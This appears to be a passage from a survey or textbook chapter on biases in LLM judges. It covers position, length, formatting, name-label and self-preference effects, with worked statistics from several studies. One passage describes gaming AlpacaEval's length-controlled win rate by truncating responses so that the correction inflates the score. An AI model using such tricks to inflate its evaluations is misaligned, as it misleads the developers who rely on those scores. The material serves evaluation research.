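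The tie rule raises measured accuracy when more than about one third of the flipped pairs have a tie as their gold label. If that share is t, a tie verdict is right on t of the flipped pairs, and a verdict from a single order is right on about (1 − t)/2. Only 24% of the MT-Bench labels in Soumik's sample are ties, but verdicts flip more often on close pairs, which people are also more likely to label as ties. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong.

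The best rule therefore depends on what the verdicts are for. When developers collect preference data for training, it makes sense to drop the pairs whose verdict flips with the order. In the example above, this shrinks the data by a fifth but raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 87.5%. Someone ranking two chatbots over thousands of questions loses little by randomising the order. On a test where every pair has a right answer, half credit or averaged probabilities avoid penalising a judge for ties that the rule created.

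## Length and formatting bias

Judging each pair in both orders does not correct a judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers. This bias is also harder to measure than position bias, because a longer answer often covers more and may be better for that reason. A candidate's position is unrelated to its quality, so any effect it has on the verdict is an error.

### Preference and bias

A judge has a length preference if it chooses the longer candidate more often than the shorter one, but it has a length bias only if it chooses the longer one more often than the content merits. For example, a judge that picks the longer answer on 65% of pairs may be judging well if the longer answer is better on about 65% of them, but it is biased if the longer answer is better on only half.

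Comparing judges with people is one way to separate length bias from a reasonable preference for longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of its twelve judges favoured the longer response more often than the human annotators did. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the preference for longer responses was +17.3% for the model judges and +12.9% for people. By that standard, only the 4.4-point difference counts as bias. *Skewed Score* (2025) builds the comparison into a regression that estimates a separate length effect for each grader, human or model.

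People may also overrate long answers, and comparing a judge with human ratings would then hide the shared bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses gold labels instead. It subtracts a judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is correct from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is correct. A judge with 85% accuracy when the longer answer is correct and 65% when the shorter one is scores +0.20, while a perfect judge scores 0 however often the longer answer is correct. But the two groups contain different questions, so an unbiased judge will also score above 0 if the questions with shorter correct answers are harder.

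The cleanest test changes an answer's length while keeping its content the same, which is difficult. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model lengthen answers and then shorten the results, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. In their sample pair, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, so a judge that prefers it may be rewarding the extra advice. The team compared three LLM judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs for each of five features. The judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

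### The repeated-list test

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list, for example, became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original answer.

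GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), although the MT-Bench prompt included an instruction to ignore length. GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

The test used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. Repetition is also the crudest kind of padding, and a judge that detects it may still favor answers with needless background or long introductions. Later results vary between models. For example, in Yin and colleagues' length test, Gemma 4 26B was far less accurate than the other two judges.

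### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik tested five judges on two contrasting sets of answer pairs. For the padded set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers and a longer version of each that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. A judge's score is the share of pairs on which it chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one, and ranges from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the longer answer on 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter on 10 and declares ties on 10 scores 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

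A score near 0 could mean that the judge recognises padding, or that it can't tell a thorough answer from a thin one. The truncated set helps distinguish between these explanations. It pairs each of 25 thorough answers, which average 485 words, with a copy cut off after about 40% of its length, so the longer answer is the better one.

| How a judge chooses | Score on padded pairs | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
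|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | +1 | 100% |
| Always the shorter answer | −1 | 0% |
| At random | about 0 | about 50% |
| By content alone | 0 or below | 100% |

Neither test is enough by itself. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores perfectly on the truncated pairs, and a judge that picks at random looks unbiased on the padded pairs.

| Judge | Score on padded pairs | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
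|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

*Results with the baseline prompt, from Soumik.*

Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer responses even when the extra length was supposed to add nothing. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to judging by content alone. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, probably too few to establish a real preference for shorter responses.

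The padded set has two flaws. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so the longer answer is the original. The longer answer also stood first in 34 pairs and second in 16, and the baseline prompt used only one order. A judge that always picked the first candidate would score (34 − 16) / 50 = +0.36 regardless of length. But position is unlikely to be the main cause of the positive scores. With a prompt that had the judge compare every pair in both orders, Llama still scored +0.56, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.32 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.36.

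Length bias varies between LLM judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias towards longer responses in three of four models and none in the fourth, Skywork.

### Markdown

Chatbots often format answers in Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content once in Markdown and once as plain prose, then showed judges each of the 50 pairs in both orders. On the same scale as before, a judge that always chooses Markdown scores +1.

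To find out whether people share the preference, two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, chose between the two versions on 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | Score on 50 pairs | Chose Markdown on the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | 57% |

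*Preference for Markdown over plain prose with the same content, from Soumik.*

Four of the five judges chose Markdown more often than the people did. Llama chose it in 73% of pairs, which understates the difference because Llama called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose prose on only 3%, while the people called no ties.

The human sample is very small. One annotator chose Markdown on 63% of pairs and the other on 50%, and they agreed on only 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 points, so the human rate could be as high as 70%, still far below the Gemini models' rates. The annotators also saw the Markdown rendered as headings and bullets. Users who see the raw symbols would probably like it less.

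Other evidence shows a stronger human preference for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 labelled pairs from a collection used to train reward models. When only one response had a list-like structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On rewritten pairs that differed mainly in structure, reward models chose the structured version about as often as people did. A model's preference for lists may therefore be a bias on some questions but match people's preferences on others.

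Soumik's results by topic are consistent with this, though each topic had only ten questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time on maths and reasoning questions, where headings and steps can make an answer easier to follow. On creative writing, their Markdown preference scores were only +0.25 and 0.00 respectively, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45.

Soumik calls style the dominant bias, but the pairs had the same content, so a judge had little besides style to judge by. The high accuracy of all three judges in Yin and colleagues' formatting test suggests that formatting matters less when one candidate is clearly better. As with position bias, the risk is greatest when a developer compares two similar models, one of which uses more bullet points.

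### Instructions and reasoning

Telling the judge to ignore length is easy but achieves little, as both the repeated-list test and Yin and colleagues' trial of detailed warnings showed. A more specific rule may work better, such as RefEval's, which discourages content that goes beyond the reference answer and so gives the judge something definite to check.

Asking for reasoning did not reduce length bias in Soumik's tests.

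| Judge | Baseline | Step-by-step | Step-by-step with rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

*Score on the padded pairs, from Soumik.*

With step-by-step analysis, four of the five scores moved towards the longer answer and one stayed the same. GPT-4o's score changed most, from neutral to a clear preference. This is probably because a longer answer gives the judge more merits to list when it describes both answers. Zeng and colleagues observed a similar effect with polished answers on LLMBar. The rubric may also contribute, since two of its five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning.

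The same step-by-step prompt did reduce the preference for Markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. Perhaps having to discuss content helps a judge detect that two differently formatted answers make the same points, whereas padding adds sentences it can credit. With the combined prompt, the preference was higher again, at +0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.73 for Claude.

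### Matching the answers before judging

Developers can also remove the difference before judging. For formatting, Soumik recommends converting both candidates to the same format, though the study did not test how well this works. Conversion is reasonable when layout doesn't matter to the answer, but it does harm when the user asked for a table or the answer contains code whose indentation matters.

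The usual way to control for length is to set a word limit. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used one in a study where two models argued for opposing answers and a judge chose between them. When a model revised its arguments after criticism, they won more often but were also much longer, so the team could not tell whether the revision or the added length had helped. The team then had models argue in 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated the longer arguments higher. To control for this, they asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

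*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) similarly controls length when comparing human-written and machine-written summaries. It keeps only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asks the models for 100 words. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sets a looser limit in its tests of biases other than length. It drops any pair in which the worse response is more than twice as long as the better one.

These limits change what the test measures. A model that writes well at its natural length may write badly in 100 words, and discarding pairs of uneven length removes cases in which one response was longer because it contained more information. The limits also don't help with existing responses that nobody can regenerate.

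### The length-controlled win rate

The remaining option is to correct the totals without changing the candidates or verdicts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses an early version of this method. It predicts a response's chance of winning from the ratio of the two responses' lengths, then takes the prediction for responses of equal length. The best-known version is in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

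AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's response to each instruction with that of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fit this formula to the judge's preferences:

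p(win) = logistic(q + w · L + d)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The term q is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and d adjusts for how hard the instruction is. L is the length term:

L = tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The tanh function keeps L between −1 and 1, so that going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. The weight w measures how strongly length affects the model's chance of winning. Once the program has fitted the formula, it sets L to 0 and averages the predictions:

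length-controlled win rate = average of logistic(q + d)

Suppose a model's answers are 500 characters longer than the baseline's on 80% of instructions and 500 shorter on the other 20%. The judge prefers the model 70% of the time when its answer is longer and 50% when it is shorter, so the raw win rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. The standard deviation of the length differences is 400, and tanh(500/400) is 0.85. Leaving out instruction difficulty, the fit has to satisfy

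q + 0.85w = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

q − 0.85w = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

This gives q = 0.42 and w = 0.50. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of logistic(0.42), or 60%. The model is still better than the baseline, but 6 points of its raw win rate came from writing longer answers more often than shorter ones.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

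| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

*Win rates before and after the correction for length, from Dubois and colleagues.*

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 could overtake the ordinary GPT-4 of June 2023 just by writing more. After the correction, the two were nearly equal, at 30.3% and 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

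A correction that compensates for short answers can be gamed. The team cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised it to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of w lowered this to 12.2%, with almost no effect on models that had not been gamed this way. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far more vulnerable, and the same truncation raised its result by 40.8 points.

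The method also needs the length difference between the model's answers and the baseline's to vary. If the model in the example always wrote 500 characters more than the baseline, there would be only one equation instead of two, and many combinations of q and w would fit it. The resulting number would then depend more on the formula and the penalty than on evidence about shorter answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this problem.

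Corrections for length remain common. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports the length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. The Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark corrects for length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model that turns verdicts into a ranking. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this correction to compare training methods without rerunning the judge. These corrections leave the individual verdicts as biased as before, so they don't help anyone who trains a model on those verdicts.

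### When the extra length is useful

The main objection is that the correction can remove credit a model deserves. If a model adds a helpful example, its answer becomes both better and longer. The weight w reflects both the judge's bias toward longer answers and the value of the example, so setting L to 0 removes both.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the two win rates with human choices. GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions under three prompts, and both people and a GPT-4 judge compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. The "quality" prompt asked for relevance and logic as well as detail.

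| GPT-4's answers | People | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Quality prompt | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

*Win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers, from Hu and colleagues.*

People chose the answers from the quality prompt two times in three, but after the length correction, those answers scored no better than ordinary ones. The raw win rate was much closer to the human figures in every case, though always a few points too high. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable.

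Their result does not contradict the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues ranked different models, whose answers differ in length partly because of each model's default style, while Hu and colleagues changed the length of one model's answers by asking it for more or less content. The human votes may also be biased by length. The raw win rate measures which answer the judge prefers as written, and the length-controlled win rate estimates which it would prefer at equal length. A developer whose users want thorough answers should not treat the length-controlled rate as the true measure of quality.

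Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers for each instruction, in ranges from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range. With lengths matched, the judge's win rates came within about a percentage point of people's. People still preferred the answers from the quality prompt, but only 58.9% of the time, so nearly half of those answers' original lead over 50% had depended on being longer. Like any word limit, the ranges may have forced GPT-4 to pad or cut its references.

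Part of the difficulty is that most instructions don't specify a length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a single model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. It proposes stating a length limit in the instruction. An answer that exceeds the limit then fails to do what the user asked, and a program can check this by counting words.

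## Names, labels and the judge's own writing

A judge can also respond to cues about who wrote a candidate answer. The prompt may use a neutral label such as "Assistant A" or name an author, such as "ChatGPT" or "a human expert". The answer's style may also be familiar to the judge, often because the judge model wrote it. A developer can delete an author's name from the prompt, but the style remains because it is part of the answer.

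### The renaming test

In the MT-Bench template, the first candidate is always "Assistant A". To find out whether judges favour the position or the name, Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants and repeated their position test on the 80 pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers.

| Judge | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% → 56.2% | 75.0% → 11.2% | 0.0% → 28.7% |
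| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 51.2% | 50.0% → 38.8% | 1.2% → 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 66.2% | 30.0% → 28.7% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.0% → 16.2% | 53.8% → 12.5% | 8.8% → 40.0% |

*Results with the default names, then with new names, from Zheng and colleagues.*

Only the names changed, so most of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first position was a preference for "Assistant A". GPT-4's consistency changed by one pair. Vicuna's consistency also barely changed, but its inconsistent verdicts went from mostly favouring the first candidate to mostly favouring the second, which the consistency score alone does not show.

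After the renaming, Claude-v1 favoured the second candidate on 23 pairs and the first on nine. It may have had a mild preference for the second position that the old label had hidden, or it may have favoured the second new name. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because each new name always appeared in the same position.

### Separating label from position

The usual swap test doesn't separate label bias from position bias, because swapping the candidates' positions also swaps their labels. A preference for the label "Assistant A" or the verdict letter A therefore looks like a preference for the first position.

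Combining both orders with both labelings gives four prompts, which can separate the effect of order from the effect of labels. The following invented figures give the probability that a judge assigns to candidate X over candidate Y.

| Prompt | X's position | X's label | Probability of X | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | A | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Second | B | 0.33 | −0.7 |
| 3 | First | B | 0.21 | −1.3 |
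| 4 | Second | A | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Take the earlier model, in which the log-odds are X's merit m plus or minus a position effect o, and add a label effect that is +l when X is A and −l when it is B. Then

m = (1.1 − 0.7 − 1.3 + 1.7) / 4 = 0.2

o = (1.1 − 1.3 + 0.7 − 1.7) / 4 = −0.3

l = (1.1 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 1.3) / 4 = 1.2

The judge strongly prefers the label A and slightly prefers the second position. The usual test runs only prompts 1 and 2, in which X wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second. This looks like a first-position effect of 0.9, but it is the sum of a label effect of 1.2 and a first-position effect of −0.3.

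The four prompts also show whether the effects add up, which two orders alone can't show. If they do, the log-odds of prompts 1 and 2 have the same sum as those of prompts 3 and 4. Here both sums are 0.4. A large difference would mean that the label matters more in one position than in the other.

A developer who only wants a fair verdict can use just prompts 1 and 2. Together they give the same merit as all four, 0.2, because the position and label effects both change sign and cancel out. The other two prompts help find the cause of a bias, for example before deciding whether new labels would help.

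### Stated authors

To test whether the reputation attached to an author's name affects a judge's verdict, researchers change the name and keep the text the same. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this with pairs, labeling responses as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. Other versions of the test state the author's age, gender or ethnicity. *BiasScope* (2026) uses "compassion fade" for a related effect, in which a judge's assessment changes when a well-known model name replaces an anonymous one.

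In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tested how false model names affect LLM judges. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best of the three posts for each title. The posts carried no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels. A judge choosing at random would pick its own post 33% of the time.

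| Judge | No label | Labelled "ChatGPT" | Labelled "Claude" | Labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | – | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | – | 51.4% | 11.3% |

*How often each judge picked its own post, by the label on that post, calculated from Saraf and colleagues.*

The "Gemini" label made all three judges, including Gemini itself, pick posts less often. Gemini picked its own posts 11.3% of the time with true labels and 51.4% of the time when the same posts were labelled "Claude". This looks like an effect of reputation rather than self-preference. The table doesn't support Saraf and colleagues' further claim that judges favoured whatever they believed to be their own. When Claude's posts were labelled "ChatGPT" and Gemini's were labelled "Claude", Claude picked its own posts more than half the time.

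The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten titles, and running the same judge repeatedly on them adds no new texts. All three labels also changed together, so when Claude's post became "Gemini", ChatGPT's post became "Claude". Some of the drop for Claude's post may therefore come from the better label on its rival. Changing one label at a time would avoid this. Ratings of single qualities, such as coherence, moved by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with up to 50 points for the choice of the best post.

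When labels use real model names, a model's reputation can't be separated from any preference a judge has for its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using only "your own selection" and "another language model" as labels. Their ten judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and the judges scored these sets from 1 to 7. The team paired a judge's own set with another model's set that the judge had scored almost equally without labels, then showed the judge each set with a true label and with a false one.

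| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

*Average scores, from Chae and colleagues.*

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the actual source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored work labeled "own" higher and work labeled "other" lower. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work.

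The judges saw one set at a time, so these numbers do not measure how many pairwise verdicts would change. If the shifts carry over to pairs, they would mostly affect close comparisons. The effect was smaller when the same judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. There, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

### Recognition and familiarity

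Most pairwise prompts don't name the models that wrote the answers, so any self-preference has to come from the text. Zheng and colleagues looked for it by comparing LLM judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team could not determine whether self-preference existed. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may change its quality.

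Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model was then given its own summary beside one from a person or another model. In one test it had to pick its own summary, and in another it had to pick the better one. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

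The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with accuracy. Labels also affected preference on XSUM, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name when the prompt attached the wrong authors. There was no clear switch on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

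Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Something else could produce both. For example, a model's own text may be more predictable to it, which could make the model more likely both to recognise the text and to prefer it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the role of predictability. They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text:

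perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(token))

Here n is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 1/10. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own output.

The study used pairs of chatbot answers with human votes from Chatbot Arena. It grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Four of the six judges in this part of the study favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

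This suggests that much self-preference is a preference for familiar (low-perplexity) text, which is most common in a judge's own output. The study could not test this on GPT-4, which had the strongest measured bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

### The problem of quality

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to correct for this by subtracting the rate at which independent judges pick those answers. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and the independent judges pick them 60% of the time, its measured bias is 10 percentage points.

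Wataoka and colleagues instead compare two kinds of accuracy:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred GPT-4's own answer, or 94.5%. It agreed on only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer, or 42.4%. Its bias, the difference between these two rates, was 0.52.

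But an unbiased judge can also score far above zero on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answers are better on 95% of pairs, people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time, and the judge always picks the better answer. People then prefer GPT-4's answer on 86% of pairs, and the judge agrees with 99% of those votes. They prefer the other answer on 14% of pairs, but most of those votes are mistakes, so the judge agrees with only 32% of them. The judge's "bias" is therefore 0.67, higher than GPT-4's. These figures are invented but plausible. People preferred GPT-4's answer on 88% of the actual pairs, and two voters with a 10% error rate would agree with each other 82% of the time, about as often as the MT-Bench labelers did on non-tied votes.

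Questions with verifiable answers avoid the noise in human votes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was right, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer, so most of its self-preference was deserved. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

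That figure may not show a strong bias, because these are questions the judge could not solve itself. A judge that makes an error when answering is likely to repeat it when judging, as happened with judges' own reference answers. It might have accepted the same wrong answer from any model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing answer stayed the same. If the judge's preference depends on having written the answer, its support should fall after the replacement:

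self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that other judge models considered the answer worse than its competitor.

| Judge | Test | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (maths) | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
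| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (knowledge) | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM (summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

*Average probabilities for selected judges, from Roytburg and colleagues.*

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. Judges varied widely, with some keeping a bias of more than 20 points and others showing none or favouring other models' wrong answers. The larger Qwen and Llama models tended to keep more of the bias. The GPT-4 result also weakens the earlier evidence from news summaries, because GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones.

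The control may remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a related model with a similar style, the judge may favour it for the same reason it favours its own, and the subtraction cancels that preference. The 10.4% is therefore a better measure of the judge's preference for its exact output than of its preference for familiar writing.

The control also weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy for self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and less often still with long reasoning. After subtracting the results for other models' wrong answers, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Reasoning probably helps a judge detect wrong answers in general without reducing its preference for its own answers.

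The blind part of the story-element study also found little self-preference in recent models. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points. But the average effect fell to 0.003 points once Chae and colleagues accounted for how good the sets were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. The sets contained no writing by the models, so this test can't rule out a preference for a familiar style.

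### Hiding names and changing judges

Removing author names is still worthwhile because it is easy and eliminates the effects of reputation and of "own" and "other" labels. It can't remove a preference that comes from the text. The prompts in the recognition, perplexity and wrong-answer tests mostly contained no names, and some judges still favoured their own answers.

Rewriting both candidates in a common style would disguise them better. Chae and colleagues did this with the research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges. But a rewrite can correct or introduce errors, and it is unsuitable when the judge should assess style.

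The more common remedy is a judge from a different model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for judging and excluding it from the systems under test. The judge then never evaluates its own output, but some candidates may still be more familiar to it than others, because model families share much of their training data. Some models are also trained directly on another model's output. Vicuna, for example, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so its style might be familiar to a GPT judge despite the different name.

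Averaging verdicts from judges of different families can offset some of their individual preferences. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged one another's answers to 500 prompts. Compared with the average rating from the other judges, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower and GLM-4-Flash 90% higher. A simpler rule for a small panel is to exclude each judge from pairs that contain an answer from its own family.

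UDA goes further by adjusting how much each verdict counts. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model's rating R changes after each comparison:

new R = R + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one verdict can move the rating. K is normally fixed, but UDA trains a small neural network to set K for each pair and soften the result to a value between 0 and 1, based partly on how closely each candidate resembles the judge's own answer to the prompt. The training target is the average rating across all judges, so training requires no human labels.

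On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method pulls every judge towards the group, which helps the worst judges most and can make a good one slightly less accurate. It also can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Only a comparison with human votes or verified answers would reveal that bias.

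## Errors caused by comparing two answers side by side

Judges from unrelated model families can still share errors caused by the pairwise prompt. Comparing two answers side by side focuses a judge on their differences, which may be in tone or breadth rather than correctness. Verdicts on separate pairs may also not form a consistent ranking. Scoring each answer alone avoids both problems but has other weaknesses.

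### How contrast magnifies surface differences

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of judging the same pairs. In the first, the judge read both candidates and picked the better one. In the second, it scored each candidate alone, and the one with the higher score won. The pairs came from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong candidate looks better on the surface, and from the first turn of MT-Bench.

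| Judge | LLMBar: comparing | LLMBar: scoring | LLMBar: PRePair | MT-Bench: comparing | MT-Bench: scoring | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 52.3% | 69.5% |

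*Accuracy by method, from Jeong and colleagues. PRePair is their remedy, explained below.*

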